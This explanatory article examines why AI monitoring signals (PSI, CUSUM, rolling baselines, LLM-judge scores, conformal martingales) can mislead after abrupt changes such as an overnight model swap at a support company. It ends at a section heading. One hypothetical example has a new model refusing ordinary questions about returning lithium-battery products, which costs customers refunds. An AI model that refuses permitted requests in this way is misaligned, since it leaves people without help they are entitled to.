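# How reliable AI monitoring signals are during abrupt changes

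## What monitoring signals measure and how an abrupt change can make them wrong

AI monitoring means measuring an AI system after it goes into use. Developers test systems before release, mostly under controlled conditions. Operators keep measuring after release because real users, new data and software updates soon take a system outside those conditions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides monitoring into six kinds. One, functionality monitoring, checks whether the system continues to work as intended. The other five cover infrastructure, interaction with people, security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

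A monitor is a procedure that turns observations of a deployed system into a reading, such as "2 percent of today's replies were refusals". It compares the reading with a reference baseline, the data or values it treats as normal, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. A frozen baseline stays as it was at a known time, such as the month after launch. A rolling baseline changes with the system because software continually recomputes it from recent data, such as the last 28 days. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that the same measurement can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and thresholds. Neither has a standard value. At the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues, practitioners were still asking whether anybody had established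 performance baselines.

### Inputs, outputs, activations, outcomes and actions

A hypothetical company runs its customer support assistant on a language model rented from a supplier. The company can monitor the inputs, which are customers' messages, and the outputs, which are the assistant's replies. It can track the replies' average length, the share in which the assistant refuses to help, and the quality score that a second language model (a "judge") gives each reply. If the assistant can also issue refunds or change delivery addresses, the company can log those actions. The log matters because, as Naveed and colleagues note, a correct final answer can hide unsafe or unnecessary actions taken along the way.

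Internal activations are the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. A company that rents a model usually cannot access them. Rao and colleagues list the lack of direct visibility into models among the gaps in current monitoring.

That leaves outcomes, such as whether the customer's problem got solved or the refund went to the right person. The company cares about these, but it learns them late or never. Lenders have had this problem for decades. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average default probability of 5 percent over the next 12 months. The lender expects five defaults but has to wait the full year to find out whether that was right. In the meantime, it checks whether its current customers still resemble the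 ones whose data it used to build the model.

Most monitors use inputs or outputs, which are available immediately, as proxies for outcomes. A proxy is informative only while its link to the outcome holds, and an abrupt change can break that link at the same time as it changes the proxy's value.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is any change over time in the distribution of inputs, outputs or outcomes. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) classifies drift by how it unfolds over time. In abrupt drift, the distribution switches at one moment, as when the supplier replaces the assistant's model overnight. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions overlap for a while. For example, the supplier might send 5 percent of conversations to the new model in the first week, half in the third and all by the fifth. The paper uses a separate term, incremental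 drift, for a distribution that itself changes smoothly. Recurring drift brings back an old distribution, such as the wave of questions about returns every January. A regime change is an abrupt change that also lasts, so the overnight replacement is a regime change if the supplier keeps the new model in place. A two-hour outage is too short to count.

Drift also differs in what changes. Write X for the input and Y for the correct outcome.

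- The inputs change, P(X), when the company launches a new product and customers start asking about it. The right answers to the old questions stay right.
- The frequency of outcomes changes, P(Y), when the share of fraudulent refund claims rises from 2 to 6 percent, while fraudulent and honest claims each look as they did before. A model that learned to expect 2 percent will now underestimate the probability of fraud in any given claim.
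- The relation between input and outcome changes, P(Y | X), when the company cuts its return period from 60 days to 30. Customers send exactly the same questions, and the old answers are now wrong.

Unfortunately, the term "concept drift" is used inconsistently. Hinder and colleagues use it for any change in the distribution that generates the data, while Naveed and colleagues reserve it for a change in the relation between input and outcome. Only two of the 94 sources monitored concept drift in this narrower sense, fewer than for any other property. This is not very surprising, since the relation can change without any change in the inputs, and detecting the change directly requires data on outcomes. But in the example of the shortened return period, which is a change of this kind, every customer who asks about a return in the second month gets a wrong answer.

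### The model replaced overnight

Suppose the supplier makes its switch on a Tuesday night, without notice. By Wednesday, the average reply has grown from 90 words to 140, refusals have risen from 2 to 6 percent of conversations, and the quality score has risen from 7.8 to 8.6 out of 10. (The company and these figures are hypothetical.) At least four explanations fit these readings.

The monitor may have correctly reported a real and harmful change. For example, the new model might treat any question about returning a product with a lithium battery as dangerous and refuse to answer. Customers would then lose refunds they are owed, and the refusal alarm would have detected the fault within a day.

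The change may also be harmless. The replies could be longer only because they now restate the order number before answering. A false alarm is one raised when the change that the monitor is meant to detect has not occurred, so whether the alarm on length is false depends on the monitor's purpose. The alarm is correct if the monitor is meant to detect changes in length, but false if the monitor is meant to detect faults, which is presumably its purpose, since its alarms go to an engineer. A detector can therefore do very well in statistical tests and still send on-call engineers many false alarms.

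The new model could also do harm that no monitor reports. Suppose it gives the wrong return deadline in fluent, polite sentences. None of the three readings measures whether a deadline is correct. The quality score has gone up, so that monitor raises no alarm if the company set a threshold only for falling quality. An engineer who investigates the alarm on length could find the restated order numbers and close the ticket without noticing the wrong deadlines. Averages can also hide harm when opposite changes cancel out. du Pisanie and colleagues describe two attributes of a loan portfolio that shift at once, one raising estimated risk and the other lowering it, so that an analyst who looks only at average risk wrongly concludes that nothing has changed. Similarly, refusals could triple for questions about returns and vanish for questions about invoices while the total stays the same.

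Finally, the measuring instrument may have changed. If the company rents its judge from the same supplier, the Tuesday update may have replaced the judge too, and the score could rise from 7.8 to 8.6 on identical replies. Credit scoring has an older version of this problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that counts recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender enters the market and runs a credit check on everybody for marketing purposes. Every potential customer now has one more enquiry on file and appears riskier, though nobody's finances have changed.

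Direct evidence shows that replacing a language-model judge with a new version can change its scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes an experiment in which successive versions of judges from three model families scored the same frozen set of proposals, whose defects human reviewers had verified. Because the proposals stayed fixed, any difference in score had to come from the judge. The paper separates three things that can change when a judge's weights change: the zero point of the scale, how the judge combines its criteria, and how finely it distinguishes between cases. The third is the worst for monitoring. After the step from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2, 93 percent of the scores in the pool fell on a single value. A company that corrected for the shift in the average would still have a judge that gives good and bad replies nearly the same score, so a monitor built on it would provide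 little information about their quality.

A fixed judge can also lose agreement with human ratings when the cases it scores change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". For example, a judge whose scores matched human ratings on 90-word replies may score 140-word replies far too high.

An alarm on the quality score is thus ambiguous. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes to resolve part of the ambiguity with anchor items, a fixed set of human-labeled cases that the operator collects before monitoring begins and has the judge score repeatedly. Replacing the assistant cannot affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. This works when the judge is replaced, but not for the kind of judge drift in *PromptOps*, where an unchanged judge keeps giving the anchors the same scores while it misjudges the new replies. The assistant and the judge may well change on the same night,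 in which case a shift in the anchor scores shows that the judge contributed to the jump but does not rule out that the assistant did too.

### The population stability index and other two-sample measures

Many drift monitors are two-sample comparisons. They take a reference window and a current window of data and compute how far apart the two distributions lie. The best-known measure is the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie and colleagues call something of an industry standard in credit scoring. It needs only the share of observations in each of several categories:

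PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

Suppose the company sorts replies into short, medium and long. The shares were 50, 30 and 20 percent before the switch and 30, 30 and 40 percent after it.

| Reply length | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / reference) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
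| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 | +0.693 | 0.139 |
| Sum | | | | | 0.241 |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and a gain in one category cannot cancel a loss in another.

By the customary rule, 0.24 is a moderate change, since values below 0.10 count as little change, values from 0.10 to 0.25 as moderate change, and higher values as significant change that requires action. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the line for significant change at 0.2, which would make 0.24 significant. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, objects that the customary cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the chance of error under them depends on the number of categories and the size of the samples. With three categories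 and 40 conversations in each window, the formula Ba recommends puts the 5 percent threshold at about 0.30, so 0.24 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 conversations in each window, the threshold drops to 0.012, and 0.24 is far more than chance would be likely to produce.

A better threshold shows whether the shares have really changed, but not whether the change is harmful, because the formula doesn't include outcomes. The index is 0.24 whether the long replies contain the steps that finally solve the customer's problem or just padding. It is also symmetric, so a change from 30/30/40 back to 50/30/20 would give the same result. If the new model wrote replies of exactly the old lengths but gave the wrong deadline in every one, the index would be zero.

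*CredWise* (2026) compares real loans from 2007–2016, which were used to train its credit-risk model, with loans from 2017 and 2018. The PSI for borrowers' use of their revolving credit rose from 0.097 in 2017 to 0.331 in 2018, going from "little change" to "action required" in a year. The paper notes that the PSI values alone do not establish that the model had got worse or why the distribution moved, and it considers them alongside the model's errors over time.

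Two other measures are common in the literature on drift. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two windows and computes how probable a gap that large would be if nothing had changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity function to check whether pairs of observations from the same window are more alike, on average, than pairs with one observation from each window. Because it compares observations in pairs, it can be used on data with many dimensions, such as numerical representations of text.

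These statistical tests have the opposite weakness to a fixed cut-off, because with enough data they detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among a bank's clients goes from 50 to 50.5 percent, with 100,000 clients in each sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15 percent, although the PSI for the same shift is only 0.0001. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of a change instead, for example by the overlap between the two distributions. For the support assistant's replies the overlap is 0.8, which means that at most 80 percent of them can be matched with an earlier reply of the same length category. That is easier to explain to a manager than 0.24, but it doesn't measure harm either.

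All of these measures also depend on a clean reference window. Hinder and colleagues warn that a badly chosen split between the two windows can hide drift, and a rolling baseline produces such a split automatically. Two weeks after the switch, half of a 28-day baseline consists of the new model's replies (if traffic is steady), so the reference shares have become 40/30/30. Compared with these, the unchanged current shares of 30/30/40 give a PSI of 0.06, which counts as little change under the customary rule. This is baseline contamination, the entry of data from after a change into the reference baseline. After four weeks, both windows contain only the new model's replies and the index is back near zero, even though nobody has decided that the new model is acceptable.

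## What theory says about false alarms, delay and moving baselines

The mathematics of detecting a change in a stream of readings began in factories in the 1920s with the Shewhart chart. The chart compares each new reading with fixed limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of the normal mean. It doesn't use earlier readings, so a small lasting change can go undetected for months. In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from one reading to the next.

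### Page's cumulative sum

Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, first converts each reading into a score z, the number of baseline standard deviations by which it exceeds the baseline mean. Suppose the support company's refusal rate normally averages 2 percent a day, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A day with 2.6 percent refusals then has a z of 1.5. The monitor keeps one running number, S, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

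S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. The chart subtracts an allowance k, often 0.5, from every reading. In normal times z averages zero, so the sum tends to fall by k per reading until it reaches the floor at zero. Without that floor, a year of normal daily readings with k = 0.5 would take the sum to about −180, and a later rise of one standard deviation would take another year to bring it back to zero. After a lasting rise of δ standard deviations, S climbs by δ − k per reading on average. A second sum, with −z in place of z, detects falls in the same way, which makes the chart two-sided.

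*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through 15 simulated readings whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations from the eighth reading on. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the upward sum develops like this:

| Reading | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (last before the change) | 0.498 | −0.002 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 1.952 | 1.452 | 1.593 |
| 9 | 1.892 | 1.392 | 2.985 |
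| 10 | 1.860 | 1.360 | 4.346 |
| 11 | 1.136 | 0.636 | 4.982 |
| 12 | 1.431 | 0.931 | 5.913 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth reading after the change. None of the 15 readings lies more than three standard deviations from the old mean, so the Shewhart limits raise no alarm.

### Average run length and delay

Average run length is the mean number of readings before an alarm. A long run is good when nothing has changed, because every alarm is then false, but after a change the run length is the detection delay and should be short. The figures below are for two-sided charts and come from the same textbook chapter, except for the row on a quarter-deviation shift, which comes from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide by the software maker JMP.

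| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

For a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM is four times as fast and still has fewer false alarms. SigmaXL, another software maker, lowers h to 4.7749 to give both charts about the same false-alarm rate, which shortens the CUSUM delay to 9.93 readings. Above about 2.5 standard deviations, the other chart is faster because a single reading is usually enough to trigger it. An overnight model replacement can cause a shift of either size, so it makes sense to run both charts, as many factories do.

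The 465 is an average, and individual runs vary widely around it. When nothing changes, run lengths roughly follow a geometric distribution, so half of first false alarms arrive within about 320 readings and about 6 percent within the first 30. A false alarm in the first month is therefore weak evidence that the monitor is badly set up.

Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer and delays longer. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulate readings whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, in the units of their version of CUSUM, the alarm comes 60 readings after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner but would also have given a false alarm at reading 112.

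### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Let f₀ be the distribution of readings before the change and f₁ the distribution after it. The general form of CUSUM adds up log(f₁(x)/f₀(x)), which is positive when a reading x is more probable under f₁ than under f₀. For a normally distributed score z whose mean rises by δ, this logarithm equals δ(z − δ/2). Dividing by the constant δ leaves z − δ/2, so Page's sum with k = δ/2 is the general form in different units. This is why Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, teaches students to set k to half the shift they want to detect.

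An ideal procedure would have the shortest average delay no matter when the change came. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, explain that no such procedure exists once one also demands an average run length of at least γ without a change. In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed to judge procedures by their worst case instead, meaning the average delay for the least favourable time of change and the least favourable readings before it. (For CUSUM, these are readings that leave S at zero just before the change.) He showed that for large γ the worst-case delay of any procedure is at least about

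ln γ / D

and that CUSUM attains this bound. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of the log ratio after the change. For a mean shift of δ standard deviations it equals δ²/2. Lorden's proof holds in the limit as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, for every γ.

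Under this formula, making false alarms 100 times rarer adds ln 100 / D readings to the delay. That is about 9 readings for a shift of one standard deviation, 37 for half a standard deviation and 920 for a tenth. An operator can therefore make false alarms very rare with little added delay if the changes that matter are large, but not if they are small.

Both theorems assume independent readings and known distributions f₀ and f₁. A later theorem by Tze Leung Lai extends Lorden's limit result to dependent readings, but it still requires knowing the distribution of each reading given the earlier ones. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, engineers often know f₀ but rarely know f₁. When f₁ is unknown, Lai averages the evidence over many possible values of the shift. A company that rents a language model has a harder problem because it must also estimate f₀ and has not been told what the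 supplier would change.

Which procedure is optimal also depends on the criterion. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart is the best procedure for raising an alarm on the first changed reading. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, which multiplies likelihood ratios and sums the products over all possible times of change. It is exactly optimal under a different measure of delay, one that suits changes arriving long after monitoring began. That is arguably closer to the situation of a deployed system than Lorden's worst case.

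### The cost of a wrong baseline

The 38 in the table above also applies when the process hasn't changed but the baseline mean is half a standard deviation too low, because this produces the same scores as an upward shift of that size. False alarms then come every 38 readings on average instead of every 465, or about 12 times as often. If the baseline mean is a quarter of a standard deviation too low, they come every 139 readings, which is still more than three times as often as with a correct baseline.

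Errors of this size are common when the baseline is short. The mean of seven independent daily readings misses the true mean by half a standard deviation or more about 19 percent of the time. With 28 readings, it misses by a quarter of a standard deviation or more equally often. Real readings are often correlated from day to day, which makes their mean less precise than that of independent readings.

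A wrong baseline can also hide a change. If the baseline mean is half a standard deviation too high, a true rise of one standard deviation looks like a rise of only half that size, and the average detection delay increases from about 10 readings to 38.

The standard deviation is also an estimate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* simulates a common way of estimating it from 25 small samples. Half of the estimates are below the true value, and a tenth are more than 10 percent too low. By a standard approximation, an estimate 10 percent too low cuts the run length of the CUSUM chart from about 465 to about 195. One remedy is to widen the limits until the run length is at least 465 for 90 percent of randomly drawn baselines. In the chapter's example, with 100 baseline readings, this widens the limits of a related chart from 2.938 to 3.384 standard deviations and lengthens the delay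 only slightly.

A frozen baseline becomes wrong after a harmless regime change. If the new model's replies are good but permanently one standard deviation longer, the chart will raise a false alarm about every ten readings until someone replaces the baseline. This is the usual argument for a rolling baseline.

### Many monitors at once

A company that watches 100 measures and tests each of them at the 1 percent level gets, on a day when nothing has changed, one false alarm on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

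1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.634

or 63 percent. Testing every day gives about 365 false alarms a year.

A stricter significance level for each test reduces false alarms but also makes real shifts harder to detect. At a level of 0.01 percent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day falls to about 1 percent. For a normally distributed reading, this raises the two-sided threshold from 2.58 to 3.89 standard deviations. If a measure has truly shifted by three standard deviations, its chance of crossing the threshold on a given day then falls from 66 to 19 percent.

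Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach argue in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) that operators often care more about the share of alarms that are false, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The standard way to control this rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times α/m, and flags it and all those before it. When many measures have really changed, this procedure is more lenient than a fixed strict level.

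Real changes are rare, though. Suppose the supplier changes the model once in 100 days, and the change moves ten of the 100 measures. If the tests at the 1 percent level catch all ten, the company receives ten correct alarms and about 100 false ones over those 100 days, so about 91 percent of its alarms are false.

The measures are also correlated. Longer replies tend to take longer to write and cost more, so a single odd day can trigger all three alarms. Correlation doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them more likely to occur together. Three simultaneous alarms are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the measures were independent.

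### How a rolling baseline absorbs a change

Many rolling baselines use exponential weights. After each reading x, the software updates the baseline B:

new B = 0.95 × old B + 0.05 × x

Suppose the readings jump by four standard deviations and stay there, and the monitor raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. The first expected reading after the jump is 4 standard deviations above the baseline. Each update moves the baseline 5 percent of the way toward the latest reading, so the second is 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 above it. The next four are 3.61, 3.43, 3.26 and 3.10 above it, and the seventh is 2.94. The alarm therefore stops after six expected readings, even though the change persists in full, and an engineer who first checks the dashboard after that sees no alarm.

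This calculation holds the standard deviation fixed, but software often recomputes that too, and the jump inflates it. After one changed reading, the exponentially weighted standard deviation has grown from 1 to about 1.33. The second changed reading, at its expected value, therefore scores 3.8 / 1.33 = 2.9, and the alarm lasts for one reading.

A jump of four standard deviations at least triggers an alarm at first, but a rolling baseline can absorb a smaller jump before any alarm occurs. If the jump is two standard deviations and the standard deviation is again held fixed, each new reading has a 16 percent chance of crossing the threshold of three against a frozen baseline. The chance of at least one alarm in 20 readings is then 97 percent. Against the rolling baseline, the chance per reading shrinks with every reading, and the chance of at least one alarm in 20 readings is about 68 percent.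 After that, the chance per reading keeps falling towards what it would be if there had been no jump.

The rolling baseline above can also make CUSUM miss a shift. With a frozen baseline, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about ten readings. With the rolling baseline, the expected gap between the readings and the baseline falls below the allowance of 0.5 after 14 readings. By then the expected increments add up to only 3.2, below the threshold of 5, and the sum tends to fall afterward. CUSUM would raise an alarm only if noise pushed the sum over the threshold.

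Gradual changes can also go undetected. If the readings rise by 0.1 standard deviations each day, the gap between them and the baseline settles at 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 standard deviations. The expected reading never crosses the threshold of three, even after 100 days, when the readings have risen by ten standard deviations. Noise still pushes about one reading in six over the threshold. If the readings rise a fifth as fast, the gap is only 0.4 and about one reading in 200 raises an alarm, even though the readings rise by more than seven standard deviations in a year.

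The problem comes from using the exponential average in place of the fixed mean, not from the average itself. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a chart that compares an exponential average of the current readings with a fixed mean. With a weight of 0.2 and suitable limits, that chart has nearly the same run lengths as CUSUM.

Detectors that start a new segment whenever they find a change can fail in a different way. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (Yoshizawa, 2022) studies an algorithm that estimates how long the current segment has lasted but begins every segment with the same initial guess about its mean. In the test data, the level changed after every ten readings. The algorithm found all the changes when the level kept returning to zero, but grew worse at detecting them as the level climbed from 0 to 80 in steps of 10. The cause is the initial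 guess of zero. Under the paper's update formulas, ten readings near 70 produce a predicted spread of about 20, when the true spread is 1, so a jump to 80 looks ordinary. Yoshizawa's fix resets the starting point after every detected change, which restores sensitivity but also makes each new level the norm without anyone approving it.

### Masking

A reference can contain the new regime before monitoring starts, for example because the supplier was already sending some conversations to the new model while the company collected its baseline. Suppose the old regime has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a share p of the reference comes from a regime shifted by Δ. The reference then has

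mean = pΔ and variance = 1 + p(1 − p)Δ²

With p = 0.1 and Δ = 6, the mean is 0.6 and the variance is 4.24, so the standard deviation is 2.06. A typical reading from the new regime scores (6 − 0.6) / 2.06 = 2.6, whereas it would score 6 against a clean reference. Statisticians call this masking, because the unusual data inflate the standard deviation used to judge them and so look less unusual. Estimates based on the median reduce the effect.

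A larger shift hardly raises the score because it also inflates the standard deviation. As Δ grows, the score approaches but never exceeds √((1 − p)/p).

| Share of the reference from the new regime | Score of a typical new reading, shift of 6 | Upper limit for any shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| 5 percent | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 20 percent | 1.8 | 2.0 |

When 10 percent of the baseline data comes from the new regime, a typical reading from that regime can't cross a threshold of three standard deviations, however extreme the regime is. Three days of data after a change make up 10.7 percent of a rolling 28-day window, so a monitor that uses such a window has about three days to raise an alarm and get someone's attention.

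### What no threshold can fix

The calculations so far concern changes that move the readings. When the company shortens its return period, the distribution of questions and replies stays the same and only the correct answers change. A monitor without outcome labels computes its alarms from the questions and replies alone, so an alarm in the month after the change is as likely as a false alarm in any other month. Lowering the threshold raises both probabilities equally, and more data of the same kind don't help.

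Hinder and colleagues draw the same boundary, writing that only changes in the distribution of the observed data matter in the unsupervised setting. In practice, other changes can sometimes affect that data indirectly. For example, customers with rejected parcels write back to complain, and their complaints change the inputs. The monitor may then raise an alarm, with a delay that depends on how long people take to notice they have lost money.

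Labels remove this obstacle, but a smaller one remains. Operators who have labels usually track the model's error rate, and Hinder and colleagues point out that this detects only changes that affect the error. If an assistant stops making mistakes on 5 percent of questions and starts making them on a different 5 percent, the error rate does not change.

A single reading may not show whether a change is temporary or permanent. Suppose refusals jump to six standard deviations above normal on one day. A one-day outage at the supplier and a permanent change of model could be equally likely to produce that reading, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. If nine out of ten such spikes in the past were outages, the probability of an outage is still 90 percent after today's spike. Only further readings can separate the two, so any monitor meant to report regime changes and ignore outliers has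 to wait for them. CUSUM with the usual settings raises an alarm immediately in this case, because one reading of 6 adds 5.5 to the sum and crosses the threshold of 5.

### Exchangeability and betting against it

Page's method requires knowing the distribution of normal readings. A newer family of methods requires only that the readings be exchangeable, meaning that a sequence of them is equally probable in any order. Independent draws from any single distribution are exchangeable, but daily message counts that dip every Sunday are not, because shuffling the days would destroy the weekly pattern.

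Exchangeability turns a rank into a probability. Take n normal reference cases, give each a score for how unusual it is, and score the new case in the same way. The conformal p-value is

p = (number of reference scores at least as high as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

If two of 99 reference scores are at least as high as the new case's score, p is 3/100. When the new case is exchangeable with the reference cases, each rank is equally likely (apart from ties), so the chance of a p-value of 0.03 or less is at most 3 percent. This holds even if the scoring rule is useless. Hennhöfer and colleagues stress that the rule's quality affects only how many real anomalies are found.

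A conformal test martingale combines many such p-values into a running measure of evidence. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and stakes all of it on every reading, where a p-value of p multiplies the wealth by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 1 halves it. If the readings are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the factor averages exactly 1, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next reading equals the present wealth. A process with this property is called a martingale. If the gambler still becomes rich, the readings are probably not exchangeable.

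Ville's inequality makes this precise. For a martingale M that starts at 1 and never becomes negative,

P(M ever reaches λ) ≤ 1/λ

If the alarm is set at a wealth of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1 percent, however long the monitor runs. This is a much stronger guarantee than an average run length of 465, under which a false alarm is certain eventually. Starting from a wealth of 1, three p-values of 0.01 in a row take the wealth to 125 and raise the alarm. A single reading would need a p-value of 0.000025 to do the same, which requires about 40,000 reference cases, so in most cases this monitor needs more than one reading to raise an alarm.

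The same idea works without p-values. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) observe that a model learned from data is almost never exactly right, so the operator learns little from an alarm that the model is wrong. They instead let the operator specify a set of acceptable distributions, and the monitor may place only bets that are fair or unfavourable under every distribution in the set. They prove that, for a broad class of such sets, any monitor with a false-alarm bound that holds for its whole lifetime has a betting counterpart that never raises the alarm later than the original monitor does.

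For the support assistant, the company might accept any refusal rate up to 3 percent. The monitor can use a bet that doubles the wealth after a refusal and multiplies it by 0.969 after any other reply. At a refusal rate of 3 percent, the expected wealth shrinks very slightly with each conversation, and it shrinks faster at lower rates. If the rate rises to 6 percent, the wealth grows by about 1.2 percent per conversation and reaches 100 after about 380 conversations. Unlike a chart with a fixed mean, this monitor keeps its false-alarm bound when the rate varies between 1 and 3 percent.

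### When the guarantee lapses

Ville's inequality limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee detection. When nothing changes, the gambler's wealth stays constant on average but shrinks on most paths. With the factor 0.5/√p, the typical loss is about 18 percent per reading, so after 100 quiet readings the wealth is around four billionths of its starting value. If a change then produces p-values of 0.01, the alarm takes 15 readings to trigger, compared with three if the change had come at the start. Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a version that spreads its bets over many starting times, which improves sensitivity to late changes and keeps the false-alarm bound under suitable conditions.

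The comparison data can absorb a change here as well. In the usual online version, each reading is added to the reference data for the next. Suppose the change comes after only ten readings and is so large that every new score exceeds every old one. The first new readings have small p-values, but new readings soon make up most of the reference data. Typical wealth peaks at about 17, when 68 percent of the data come from the new regime, and then declines, usually without ever reaching the alarm threshold of 100. No change in those scores, however extreme, would do better, because ranks do not measure how far apart the scores are.

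Freezing the reference set avoids absorption but weakens the guarantee. A p-value from a fixed reference set is valid on average over all the sets the company could have drawn, but the company has only one. An unlucky set skews every p-value in the same direction, just as a wrong mean skews every z. For this reason, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe their fixed-reference plots as illustrative and say that Ville's bound requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. They also offer a correction that makes the individual p-values valid for, say, 90 percent of possible reference sets, though this reduces power.

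The same fixed scoring rule has to score both the reference cases and the new ones. A system that keeps learning from the data used to monitor it can break this condition, and the p-values may then shift without any regime change.

Exchangeability also fails for harmless reasons. A weekly cycle, slow growth in traffic or a correlation between neighbouring days makes some orders of the data more likely than others, and the gambler can profit from these patterns. The resulting alarm correctly signals that exchangeability has failed, but it is a false alarm for a company that wants to detect faults, and the 1 percent bound doesn't cover it.

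Weighted conformal methods can partly correct for one kind of harmless change, a shift in the inputs alone. They give a reference case more weight if cases like it have become more common. According to Hennhöfer and colleagues, this requires that what counts as "normal" for a given input hasn't changed and that the old data cover the new inputs. An operator without outcome labels can't check the first condition, and the second often fails after an abrupt change. For example, reweighting last year's conversations can't supply questions about a product released today.

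## Controlled tests of drift detectors

Operators of a deployed system rarely know exactly when a change began, or whether one occurred, so they can't say how many alarms were false. Researchers avoid this problem by inserting a change into a data stream at a known point. They run a drift detector, the part of a monitor that decides when to raise an alarm, over the whole stream. Then they count the false alarms and missed changes and measure the detection delay.

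Most of these streams come from generators, small programs that create artificial cases and label them by a rule. The SEA generator, for example, gives each case three random numbers and labels it according to whether the sum of two of them exceeds a threshold. Moving the threshold midway through the stream changes the correct labels without changing the inputs, much as happened when the support company shortened its return period.

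Many detectors in these tests track the errors of a model that predicts each label before it arrives. The drift detection method (DDM) raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its lowest level so far. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and raises an alarm when the newer part differs too much from the older part. Other detectors compare only the inputs and need no labels.

### How benchmarks score an alarm

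An alarm counts as correct if it falls within a detection window after the change, but benchmarks differ in how they score further alarms in the same window. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) leaves them out of the score. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) counts each of them as correct when computing precision, the share of alarms that are correct. If a detector raises ten alarms inside the window and five outside it, five of six alarms (83 percent) are false under the first method, compared with five of 15 (33 percent) under the second.

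The results also depend on the model whose errors the detector tracks. Iovine and colleagues ran three detectors on the same artificial stream with three different models. The table gives the mean number of readings between false alarms.

| Model | ADWIN | CUSUM | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9,728 | 91,195 | 238,456 |
| Hoeffding tree | 6,846 | 70,801 | 1,408 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 4,365 | 28,891 | 23,130 |

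DDM has by far the fewest false alarms when used with Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, but the most when used with a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive. It has about 170 times as many false alarms with the tree as with Naive Bayes. A gap that large is hard to dismiss, even though the largest figures may rest on only a handful of false alarms.

To remove this influence, Iovine and colleagues gave ten detectors the errors of one very simple model, which predicts the most common recent label among similar cases. Across 16 streams, no detector was best on every measure. ADWIN ranked highest for detecting changes but was prone to false alarms, while DDM raised few false alarms but was slow. Detectors generally did better on abrupt changes than on gradual ones, which is encouraging for operators concerned about an overnight model replacement, provided they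 have labels.

### What the design leaves out

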